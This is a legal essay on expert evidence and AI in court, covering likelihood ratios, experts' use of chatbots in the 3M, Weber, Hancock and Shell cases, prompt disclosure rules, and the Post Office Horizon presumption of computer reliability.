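A jury's freedom to reject expert evidence is also limited. In R v Brennan (2014), the jury convicted a man of murder although the only psychiatrist in the case firmly supported his defence of diminished responsibility. The Court of Appeal substituted manslaughter because the evidence gave the jury no rational basis for rejecting her opinion. The same reasoning could protect a defendant if a reliable DNA program excluded him as the source of a sample and the prosecution offered no other explanation for the result.

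### What an English expert's report must contain

In English criminal cases, procedural rules turn much of this into a checklist. *Part 19 Expert Evidence*, from the 2020 version of the rules, requires a report to set out:

- the expert's qualifications, experience and accreditation;
- the literature and the facts that the expert relied on;
- the range of opinion, if there is one, and the reasons for the expert's own view;
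- any qualification to the conclusion; and
- the information the court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit.

*The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025) replaced the 2020 version on 6 October 2025, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee. They keep the same numbers and headings for this part, but experts should work from the new text.

Under the 2020 requirements, an expert who relies on somebody else's test or measurement must name that person, give their qualifications and certify that they had personal knowledge of the matter. This fits software badly because, for a face match, it would identify the officer who ran the search but not the program, its version or its threshold. The expert should include those details anyway, because the court needs them to judge reliability.

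The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) added a requirement that experts disclose in their reports any relevant warning from a regulator and any past finding against them, even a resolved one. For example, an expert who used a face-matching method would have to disclose any warning about it from the Forensic Science Regulator.

According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026), members agreed in June that reports should also state who regulates the expert, or that nobody does, but they postponed a final decision. They also agreed that procedural rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which judges still decide under the common law. A judge can therefore exclude the evidence even if the expert has completed the whole checklist.

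### The ultimate issue

An ultimate issue is a question that the jury must answer to decide the case, such as who fired the gun. Many American states once barred witnesses from answering such questions, for fear that jurors would adopt the witness's answer. But the rule excluded testimony where jurors most needed help, and the federal courts abandoned it in 1975. Under Rule 704(a), an opinion is not objectionable just because it covers an ultimate issue. A face examiner may tell a federal jury that the robber in the picture is the defendant, if the opinion satisfies the other rules of evidence, including the reliability test.

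Congress created an exception in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. Experts on both sides had testified about his sanity. Rule 704(b) now forbids an expert in a criminal case to give an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that forms part of the crime or of a defence.

In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court read the exception narrowly. Delilah Diaz had driven into the United States from Mexico with 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in the car, and said she didn't know it was there. A federal agent testified that most couriers know what they are carrying. The justices allowed the testimony by six votes to three, because the jury still had to decide whether Diaz was like most couriers. If the agent had said that all couriers know, he would have been giving an opinion about what Diaz knew.

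Justice Gorsuch pointed out in dissent that the agent could not have testified that Diaz herself "most likely knew". He thought it made little sense to allow the same claim about a group that included her. He also asked what the court would do with an expert who said that 99% of couriers know.

Classifiers make Gorsuch's question more pressing because they can put a defendant in a very small group. Suppose a company trains software on the phone messages of past couriers. An expert could not testify that, according to the software, there is a 97% chance that this defendant knew about the drugs. But the expert might try testifying that 97% of couriers with scores like the defendant's knew about the drugs. That statement is formally about a group, though the software picked the group to fit the defendant. It might satisfy Rule 704(b) as the majority read it, but the judge should exclude it as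 misleading. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, stressed that judges keep this power and can also warn jurors about such evidence.

The 97% would also depend on how the company decided which past couriers had known. If it used convictions, the figure would partly reflect what earlier juries had believed. Gorsuch saw a similar circularity in the agent's evidence. Testimony that most couriers know helps to convict another courier, and that conviction then seems to support the same testimony in the next trial.

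Rule 704(b) applies only to expert witnesses, but that would be a poor reason to let a prosecutor introduce a score through an ordinary officer who reads it off a screen. An officer who can't explain the score is even less use to the jury than an expert.

English criminal trials retain a version of the old bar on witnesses giving opinions on the final question. The textbook chapter *Evidence of Opinion* describes a case in which a police officer could tell the jury what the drugs were worth but should not have said that the defendant intended to supply them. Judges have left little of this rule in place for experts. An expert may usually give an opinion on the final question, as the Court of Appeal accepted in *Regina v Stockwell* (1993), as long as jurors know that they can reject it.

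English judges have disagreed about how strongly a face comparison expert may speak. In *R v Gray* (2003), the court thought that such experts should generally only point out facial features. A year later, in *R v Gardner*, another panel found no rule against saying how probable it was that two images showed the same person. In *R v Hookway*, the defence complained that no database showed how many other people might look like the accused. The court upheld the decision to let the jury consider the comparison, although it was the only evidence. A well-tested classifier could supply part of this missing information, because its testers can count how often pictures of two different people score as high as the pair in the case.

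### Why an expert should give a likelihood ratio

An expert can use those counts to calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if one account is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival account is true

For a simple flag, this is the recall divided by the false alarm rate. A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2% gives a ratio of 47.5, so a flag is 47.5 times more probable for an item that belongs to the category than for one that doesn't. The ratio leaves out the base rate, so to get the probability that a flagged item belongs, somebody has to combine the ratio with the odds before the test:

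odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a DNA result has a likelihood ratio of 10,000 because the true source would certainly match and one unrelated person in 10,000 would match by chance. The source could be any of 100,000 people, all equally likely before the test. The defendant is one of them, and he matches. The odds that he is the source were 1 to 99,999, and the match raises them to 10,000 to 99,999, or about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

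Counting people gives the same answer, as it did for the face search. About ten people would match by chance, in addition to the real source, so the defendant is one of about eleven people who match.

The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. An example is concluding that the defendant has a 99.99% chance of being the source because an innocent person has only a 0.01% chance of matching. The 99.99% would be right only if the defendant had been as likely as not to be the source before anyone tested the DNA.

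| Equally likely people before the test | Chance that the person who matches is the source |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.99% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 1% |

The DNA result is equally strong in every row. The pool depends on the rest of the evidence, such as who had a key and who was abroad, and a DNA analyst is no better than a juror at assessing that. If the analyst allows for that evidence and announces a probability of guilt, jurors who hear about the key from another witness may count it twice. An analyst who gives only the ratio avoids both problems, and jurors can then add the other evidence themselves. If that evidence is independent of the DNA and has a combined ratio of 100, it raises the 9% to about 91%.

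The doctor in the South Australian case made the same kind of mistake. His study showed that 95% of males over 16 had reached a certain stage of development. He concluded that anyone who had reached that stage had a 95% chance of being over 16. But most boys of 15 have reached it too. Suppose 80% of them have, and a court is looking at pictures of 100 boys of 15 and 100 males over 16. Of the 175 who have reached the stage, only 95 (54%) are over 16. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so the doctor's evidence was almost useless.

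Justice Bleby spotted the error but then made a similar one. He wrote that someone who had not reached the stage would have a 95% chance of being under 16. In the example, 25 people have not reached it and 20 of them are under 16, so the chance is 80%. Since a judge made this kind of mistake just after explaining it, experts should not expect jurors to avoid it without help.

Many people find likelihood ratios hard to understand, and in R v Adams (1996) the Court of Appeal strongly discouraged asking jurors to combine them mathematically with the other evidence. An expert can give the same information by saying, for example, that about ten other people in a town of 100,000 would match. The ratio also depends on the alternative explanation being considered. A brother is much more likely than a stranger to share someone's DNA profile, so a ratio calculated for strangers is too high if the defence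 blames the brother. Calculating a ratio also requires data. In R v T (2010), a case about shoe marks, the same court objected to experts using a formula for likelihood ratios without reliable statistics on how common the shoes were.

If tests on similar pictures gave a ratio of 500 for a face match, an expert's possible statements would compare as follows:

| Statement | Should the expert say it? |
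|---|---|
| "The pictures scored 0.87." | Yes, but jurors also need the test results to know what the score means. |
| "A score this high is about 500 times more probable if they show the same man than if they show two strangers." | Yes. |
| "There is a 99.8% chance that it is him." | No. This assumes that he was as likely as not to be the man before the comparison. |
| "He committed the robbery." | No. The comparison concerns only who is in the picture. |

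### Whose DNA, and who did what

A very high likelihood ratio can concern a question that hardly matters to the case. In the STRmix case, the ratio of 49 million concerned whether the DNA on the pistol was Gissantaner's, but he was charged with possessing the pistol. The defence could accept that the DNA was his and suggest that his housemate had transferred it to the pistol from something they had both touched.

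An expert assessing that suggestion would have to ask how probable this amount of his DNA would be if he had held the pistol, and how probable if he had never touched it. If we invent figures of 60% and 20%, the likelihood ratio for holding the pistol is only 3. Real figures would have to come from experiments on how DNA moves between people and objects. The program's 49 million can't replace those experiments because the DNA would be his on either account.

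Even proof that the defendant held the pistol might not settle the charge, because the jury would also have to decide whether he knowingly possessed it. An expert who moves from whose DNA is on the pistol to how it got there needs separate data, and should tell the jury that they are now addressing a different question.

### Should jurors understand the expert or trust the expert?

In 1993 the American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether experts should educate fact-finders or expect them to defer. An expert educates jurors by explaining enough for them to follow the reasoning and judge it, whereas jurors who defer accept the conclusion because of who gave it. Allen and Miller favoured education because fact-finders are supposed to reach their decision by thinking about the evidence, which a juror who just picks the more distinguished of two experts hasn't done. The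 judges in Davie and Kennedy v Cordia took much the same view.

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks this expects too much. Jurors can't learn in a week what an expert learned over a career, and judges are not much better at assessing scientific methods. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), he proposed that courts should instead ask what the relevant community of experts believes, and accept it. Most people already treat medicine this way, trusting what doctors broadly agree on without reading the clinical trials.

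One objection is that somebody must decide which community counts, and people who make a living from a method may agree that it works. American dentists testified for decades that they could identify attackers from bite marks, and courts believed them, but DNA tests later cleared some of the people juries had convicted. A community also seldom has a view about a single case. Researchers might agree that a face-matching program works on clear portraits but have no opinion about a blurred picture from one shop. There may be no consensus about a new commercial product, because hardly anyone outside the company has tested it.

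The South Australian case gives some support to each side. The magistrate deferred to a doctor who had misunderstood his own study, and the appeal judge found the mistake by working through the reasoning. But the judge's own slip supports Cheng's doubts about how well lawyers handle science.

Jurors must defer to some extent, because they can't repeat a laboratory's tests and have to trust that it reported them honestly. But they can understand what the tests measured and whether the conditions resembled those in the case. The expert should explain both, and the law is right to require it.

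It is less clear what an expert can teach when nobody can explain how a model reached its answer. A fingerprint examiner can point to the ridges that match, but an engineer usually can't say why a neural network gave two faces a score of 0.87. In Kennedy v Cordia, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier Scottish judge's remark that "what carries weight is the reasoning, not the conclusion". On a strict reading of that remark, the score would carry no weight.

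Requiring an expert to explain how a neural network reaches its output would be too strict. A dog handler can't explain how a dog recognises heroin, but can hide packages and count the dog's mistakes. An expert can test a network the same way, and jurors can follow the expert's reasoning from the test results to the case. But they can't see whether the model went wrong this time. If a fingerprint examiner misreads a ridge, another examiner can show the jury, whereas nobody may notice that a network matched two men because they wore the same glasses. A chatbot's written reasons don't solve the problem, because they may not describe what actually produced its answer.

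An expert can partly make up for this by testing the model in the conditions of the case. Suppose the expert photographs 50 volunteers with the shop's own camera, in the same light, and compares each picture with portraits of the other 49, making 2,450 comparisons between different people. If none scores 0.87 or more, the true rate of such scores is below about 1 in 800 by the usual rule of thumb. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because the comparisons reuse the same 50 faces. The experiment might support a likelihood ratio in the hundreds but not one of 10,000, and jurors could understand why without knowing about neural networks.

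## When an expert has used AI to form the opinion

Experts sometimes use AI and present the result as their own opinion. A chatbot can check an accountant's sums, search a historian's sources or write much of an engineer's report, and the jury may never hear about it. Judges have generally let experts use such tools, but they object when an expert's only real reason for a conclusion is that the tool produced it.

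No court has turned this into a single test, but four checks cover the reported cases:

1. What did the expert ask the tool?
2. What information did the expert give it?
3. What did the expert verify?
4. Can the expert defend the result without it?

The order matters because verification can't correct the bias introduced by a slanted question. An expert who asks AI only for evidence on one side may confirm that every item is genuine and still give the court a false picture.

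### What the expert asked

In 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* reports that homeowners sued 3M, alleging it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, as its expert and paid $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

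Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs' lawyers learned that Autenrieth had used ChatGPT. They received 14,000 pages of documents the day before his deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. They quickly scanned the documents with another chatbot and found a five-page "Citation Overlay" that looked like AI output. The deposition stopped for three hours while Autenrieth gathered his chat history, which came to about 350 pages.

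The expert had asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". As an expert on 3M's standard of care, he was supposed to work out whether 3M was at fault, but his prompt assumed that it was not. ChatGPT would probably have written a similar defence of any company he named, so its answer was not evidence about 3M. He had also uploaded photographs of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. An engineer could reasonably do that with an unfamiliar part, but should then confirm the answer in the manufacturer's manual.

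At trial the plaintiffs' lawyers called Autenrieth as a witness themselves and suggested that AI had written 90% of his report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* puts the figure at more than 80%, but both figures come from the lawyers. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M. It might have reached the same verdict without the chat history, so the verdict doesn't show how much the chat history affected the outcome.

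### What the expert put in

In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York court that handles estates and trusts had to decide whether a trustee had kept a house in the Bahamas for too long. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the trust would have earned if it had sold the house in 2004 and put $250,000 into an index fund. He cross-checked the calculation with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but could not remember what he had typed or say what sources the chatbot had used.

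Judge Schopf typed a question about the same investment into Copilot on three court computers. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability, although the figures are within about 0.3% of each other.

The start date was a much bigger problem, because the trust did not own the house until 2008 and Ranson had counted more than three years too many. At a steady 8% a year, three extra years would inflate the result by about 26%. Perfect arithmetic would not have corrected this error, because Copilot could check only the calculation that Ranson gave it. He had also left out the $485,000 that the trust received when it sold the house in 2022.

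Schopf rejected the damages figures for reasons like these, and found that, in any case, the trustee had not breached her duties. He did not need to discuss AI to decide the case, but he also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should then hold a hearing on whether the method is generally accepted, which is New York's test for scientific evidence. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, a law professor objected to a special rule for AI. An expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the numbers, and the same duty would cover the use of a chatbot.

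### What the expert checked

*Kohls v. Ellison*, a 2025 case in the federal district court in Minnesota, concerned a state law against using deepfakes to influence elections. Minnesota's attorney general defended the law with a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

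Hancock had drafted it with GPT-4o, a language model. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he had typed "[cite]" wherever he meant to add a reference later, and did not notice that the model had replaced these placeholders with made-up references. One of them should have been a reference to an article he had written himself.

Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that this was an honest mistake and did not fault Hancock for using AI. She still excluded the whole declaration and refused to consider a corrected one, because he had signed the original under penalty of perjury. She was troubled that he normally checked the references in his academic articles with software but had not done so for a court. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

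Hancock stood by every point that the invented articles were cited to support, and he could probably have defended those points without GPT-4o. The ruling is therefore strict, but easy to justify, because a judge can't check every footnote and one false reference is a reason to doubt the others. The attorney general still had his other expert, whose declaration Provinzino admitted.

The right check depends on what the tool produced. An expert can check a citation by opening the article, or a calculation by redoing it in a spreadsheet. If the tool picked documents from a collection, the expert has to check a sample of the ones it rejected.

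### What is left without the tool

A federal court in New York let an expert use ChatGPT to confirm an alternative design in a product liability case, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. Confirming an opinion is the safest kind of use, because an expert who already has reasons for a design can defend it without the chat. If the plaintiffs were right about how much of the 3M report came from ChatGPT, Autenrieth would have had very little to support it without the chat.

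Some experts can't do the work without software. DNA analysts who use programs like STRmix can cite published tests in place of independent reasons for their conclusions. Schopf contrasted Copilot with the DNA software that New York's highest court approved in People v. Wakefield (2022), after a full hearing with testimony about the mathematics and published studies. Ranson insisted that experts in his field generally accepted tools like Copilot, but he could not name a publication that supported this. An expert should therefore have either independent reasons or good test results for the software on that particular task.

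### Protected drafts and open facts

The other side can make these checks only if it can see what the expert did. In US federal civil cases, Rule 26 requires an expert's report to give the basis for the opinions and the "facts or data considered" in forming them. But since 2010 the rule has protected draft reports and most communications between lawyers and experts from disclosure. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that routine demands for drafts had raised costs and led lawyers and experts to communicate less openly.

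Courts commonly interpret "considered" to cover whatever an expert read while forming the opinion, even if the expert says it made no difference. In Wenk v. O'Reilly, the court refused to protect an expert's own notes because they contained facts as well as analysis.

A single chat can contain both facts and drafting. The documents an expert uploads are facts, and the AI's summary of the evidence probably is too. A request to shorten a paragraph the expert has already written is part of drafting. For whole reports, courts ask whether the expert substantially participated in preparing the report. Someone else may type it if it states the expert's views, but the court in Manning v. Crockett held that an expert does not "prepare" a report by signing an opinion that someone else invented.

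By that standard, a federal judge would have had little reason to protect a report that ChatGPT had mostly written. The 3M case doesn't settle the point, because it was in a Texas state court and the judge never ordered Autenrieth to hand over the chats.

### The Shell prompts

The expert in the leading federal case was much more careful. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell for failing to prepare an oil terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for storms and rising seas. The foundation hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to assess what Shell had known about the risks. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used GPT-4o on a private server to filter the documents Shell had disclosed.

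Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) quotes her testimony that she used AI "as a sieve". She said that she had then read every document the model picked out and that AI had generated nothing in her report, according to Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026). Shell asked for the prompts, and the foundation gave three reasons for refusing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) reproduces the order of 18 May 2026 in which Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected all three:

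- **Prompts are outside the scope of discovery.** Farrish held that the other side may examine an expert's methodology, and that narrowing down the documents was part of it.
- **The parties had agreed not to seek each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications".** He held that such an agreement must be "quite clear", and this one did not clearly cover prompts.
- **There was nothing left to produce, because the team had used only "search terms".** Kaurov's own sworn statement mentioned prompts, so Farrish ordered the foundation to search again and give a signed answer.

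In November 2026, Judge Vernon Oliver overruled every objection to the order and affirmed it. The district court had stayed the order in June, and some commentaries still describe it as stayed. Oliver added a second ground for the order, that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the "basis" for her opinions. The foundation has until 18 December to comply.

The foundation may have little to hand over, since Kaurov did not keep a complete log. If a diligent search finds nothing more, the foundation must say so in a signed response, and the court can punish it if that is untrue. Microsoft, whose server the team used, may have kept temporary copies, but the team ran its searches between March and July 2025, so those copies may no longer exist.

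### Are prompts method or draft thinking?

A filter can slant an opinion even if the expert reads every document that gets through. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents about storm risk, and employees sound worried in 300 of them. An assistant asks the model for documents in which employees express concern. The model returns 280 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700. The expert reads all 350, finds concern in 80% of them, and concludes that the company was generally alarmed, although only 30% of all the documents express concern. A reader could discover the problem from the prompt but not from her report. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) similarly notes that prompts can reveal the expert's assumptions and how the expert limited the search.

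How an expert used AI to select documents matters more for some opinions than for others. If she claims only that the company knew about the risk, a few genuine memos may prove it, however she found them. But a claim about what most employees thought needs a fair sample of their documents.

The argument against disclosure is that prompts are a way of thinking aloud, in which people try a question, dislike the answer and try another. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) compares some of these exchanges to preliminary research that an expert later discards, and warns of demands for every chat log and revision. The foundation also argued that the one precedent Farrish cited did not concern an expert. Mondaq's *The Emerging Framework On AI Prompts, Privilege, And Discovery* (2026) notes that courts have strongly protected lawyers' own prompts because they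 reveal how the lawyers think. If experts know that opponents will read every prompt, they may stop keeping records, much as they avoided writing things down before 2010.

Shell replied that AI is "not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules" (Kim, 2026, *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts*, Law360). That is a good answer to the comparison with lawyers, because an expert asks the jury to believe an opinion, while a lawyer openly argues for one side. Courts have never given an expert's private notes the same protection as a lawyer's.

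It is sensible to treat a prompt as part of the expert's method if the expert used it to choose or analyse evidence, and as drafting if the expert used it to polish a sentence. Discarded searches can be part of the method even though they look like drafting. An expert who tries ten searches and keeps the one with the most helpful results has made a choice that affects the opinion, and should therefore keep a record of all ten.

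Shell needs the prompts less than many opponents would, because the documents came from its own files. It can look for what Oreskes missed and ask her about it in court. The list of documents the model selected might be more useful than the prompts, since Shell could compare it with everything it had disclosed. But National Law Review's *The New Litigation Metadata* reports that the May order covered prompts and queries and did not require every output.

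### Permission and disclosure

Federal lawyers usually have to ask an expert about any use of AI, because they can seldom detect it themselves. In Taction Technology v. Apple, Apple argued that an expert must have used AI because her corrected report contained more dashes, and the court called this evidence "unimpressive". Google adds hidden statistical marks to text from its Gemini app, and Anthropic has announced something similar for future Claude models. Such marks can show that a particular model probably wrote a passage, but not whether the expert checked it.

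New South Wales makes experts ask first. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), also known as Practice Note SC Gen 23, took effect on 3 February 2025. An expert needs the court's permission before using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report. The application must identify:

- the proposed use and its benefit;
- the program, its version and any confidentiality settings; and
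- the documents that the expert wants to enter.

An expert who gets permission must say which parts of the report drew on AI and attach a record of the prompts and settings, unless the court waives the record. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the same rules, as does the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) from January 2026.

The practice note covers software that creates new content and exempts spelling and grammar checkers. So a face-matching program that only produces a score would apparently need no permission, although a wrong match could do far more harm than a badly written paragraph.

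Florida, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to disclose AI use. Since June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing there has vouched that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. That rule might not have covered Hancock's invented sources, which were academic articles. Ontario's draft civil rules would require disclosure, including from experts. According to Baker Botts, papers for an October meeting of the U.S. federal civil rules committee recommended against adding an AI certificate to the rule on lawyers' signatures.

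If these rules had applied to 3M's expert, they would have had quite different effects:

| Rule | What it would have required | Would "0% at fault" have come out? |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales practice note | Permission before he used ChatGPT, then a record of the prompts attached to the report | Yes, unless the court waived the record |
| Matter of Weber | Disclosure by 3M's lawyers before they offered the report, then a hearing on the method | Probably, at the hearing |
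| Federal Rule 26, as the Shell judges read it | Disclosure of prompts that chose or analysed evidence | Probably, if ChatGPT supplied the analysis |
| Ontario's draft | Disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts | Yes |
| Florida's rule | Accurate legal citations in anything filed with the court | No |

England's criminal rules would have required an expert to list the literature and facts behind the report, but they would not clearly have required the expert to disclose an instruction given to a chatbot.

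Ontario's draft calls for information about how the AI was trained, which Autenrieth could not have given in any detail because OpenAI does not publish exactly how it trains ChatGPT. His prompts, all of which he had, would have been more useful to the court.

Asking permission first would catch some bad uses, but the judge would decide before the expert had written any prompts, and an application to use ChatGPT "to help organise and draft the report" might sound harmless. The attached record would be more likely to expose a request like Autenrieth's, but the practice note lets a judge waive it when it is too long, and 350 pages might well be too long. In that case the judge should ask for the prompts alone, which would be much shorter and would still include the request to show that 3M was 0% at fault.

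## Giving the other side the means to test the machine

The homeowners' lawyers in the 3M case could ask the expert in court why he had typed his prompts, but they could not have questioned ChatGPT in the same way. Cross-examination can reveal that a witness saw badly, forgot or lied. A program can instead contain a programmer's mistake or an assumption that doesn't fit the case, and nobody can expose either by asking the program questions.

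The other side therefore needs different means of testing the output, and each reveals different faults:

| Material | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation studies | Frequent errors, and poor results for particular groups or kinds of image | Rare faults, and anything that went wrong only in this case |
| Error logs | Faults that users or engineers noticed | Faults that nobody noticed or recorded |
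| Version history | A fault that engineers repaired later, or a difference between the version tested and the version used | Faults that nobody has repaired |
| Source code, the instructions programmers wrote | Mistakes in carrying out the method, and undisclosed shortcuts | What a neural network learned from its training data |
| Access to run the system | Results that change when someone slightly alters the input or a setting | Faults that appear only in conditions nobody recreates |
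| A witness who understands the system | Wrong settings, misuse and doubtful assumptions | Whatever the witness doesn't know |

Software with a serious fault can still do very well in a validation study. Suppose a bug corrupts one transaction in 100,000. A tester who runs 10,000 transactions has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but a business that handles ten million transactions a day will have about 100 corrupted ones daily. If staff reported the errors and somebody recorded the reports, the error log would show the problem within a week.

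Source code is most useful for a program whose rules people wrote, such as an accounting system or a DNA calculator. A face-matching network's behaviour depends mostly on millions of numbers set during training, and an expert learns much less from reading them than from testing the network.

### Section 69 and its repeal

English law once required some of this checking before a court could consider a computer document. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party relying on the document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

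The test was easier to pass than it sounds. In R v Shephard (1993), a shoplifting case that depended on till rolls, the House of Lords held that the prosecutor did not need an engineer to confirm that the tills had been working, and could rely on a store detective who was familiar with them.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone typing in the wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, a change the Post Office supported, according to a Computer Weekly headline. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly.

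The presumption is officially only a starting point. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if someone shows the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it was. Showing that it may not have been working requires little proof, but the logs and engineers' reports a defendant would need usually belong to the system's owner, which in the Horizon cases was also the prosecutor.

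### The Post Office prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as missing money. According to the Law Society Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a computer that was not operating properly. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the cases and decided what to disclose to the defence.

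A shortfall reported by Horizon was not good evidence of theft, even though the software handled most transactions correctly and the Post Office insisted that it was robust. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and in one year the software wrongly reports a large shortfall at 50 of them while subpostmasters steal from another 50. The software is right about 99.5% of branches, but half of the subpostmasters with a shortfall to explain are innocent.

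Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £75,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. Days before the trial, the Post Office's legal department received a document about a bug that stopped some branches' accounts from balancing, but nobody gave it to the defence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters had neither the computing nor the accountancy skills to find such faults themselves.

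### Was the presumption to blame?

It is less clear that the presumption caused the Horizon disaster than ministers and campaigners often suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that its writer knew of no case involving a subpostmaster in which anyone had quoted the presumption.

The Post Office's decision to withhold the document about the bug probably did more of the direct harm in Misra's case than the presumption did. Without the presumption, but with the document still withheld, the prosecution would have called the same engineer and the jury might well have believed him. If the presumption had applied but the Post Office had handed the document over, her lawyers would have had the kind of evidence that rebuts it.

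The Court of Appeal took much the same view in Hamilton v Post Office in 2021, when it quashed 39 convictions because of the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. It found that the Post Office had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating the shortfalls Horizon showed as real losses and leaving defendants to show otherwise. In the civil case against Lee Castleton in 2007, the judge put the burden on him because he had signed the branch's accounts, so repealing a presumption about computers would not have removed it.

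The Post Office's previous accounting program, Capture, is another reason for doubt. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters since he was an MP, told the House of Lords that Capture was faulty and ran from floppy disks that could be corrupt. Capture dates from the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force, so if it led to false convictions, the old rule did not prevent them. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that the Post Office was opposing an appeal over Capture, although an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

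The presumption still does harm that is harder to trace to one trial. It lets a prosecutor bring a case without checking that the software works. It also makes a request for error logs look like a fishing expedition, because the defendant seems to be seeking a fault that the law assumes isn't there. Reformers are right to want to remove the presumption, but they would also have to make sure defendants get the logs.

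### What Parliament and the ministry have done

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was fit for purpose. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection, and to leave out evidence that a device merely records. Its examples of recorded evidence were text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of a phone's contents.

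A breathalyser seems to fall on the generating side of that line, because it calculates a figure from a chemical or optical measurement. Officials approve each model and police check its calibration, which is a good reason to treat it more leniently, but that reason doesn't depend on whether the device records or generates.

The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. Ten months later, the justice minister Baroness Levitt told the Lords that officials were still evaluating the answers. She was responding to Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill, from the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti, which would simply have brought back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* reproduces the amendment. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, had presented the amendment as a safeguard against another Horizon scandal.

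Levitt accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, she objected that criminal courts use computer evidence constantly. Emails, medical records, vehicle licensing printouts and defendants' criminal records all come from computers, and she feared that a duty to prove each one reliable could bring the courts to a standstill. She saw a much stronger case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

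The worry about delay is reasonable. If a magistrates' court has 40 speeding cases in a day and must hear half an hour of evidence about the camera in each, it needs 20 hours. Chakrabarti's second attempt, Amendment 21, largely dealt with this problem. It would have abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenged it;
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it; or
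- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

Courts would have admitted most texts and printouts under the first two. The amendment's weakness is that people who can't examine how a system works often don't challenge it. Jo Hamilton, one of the subpostmasters cleared in 2021, had pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Even under the amendment, unchallenged evidence would have gone before the court in her case.

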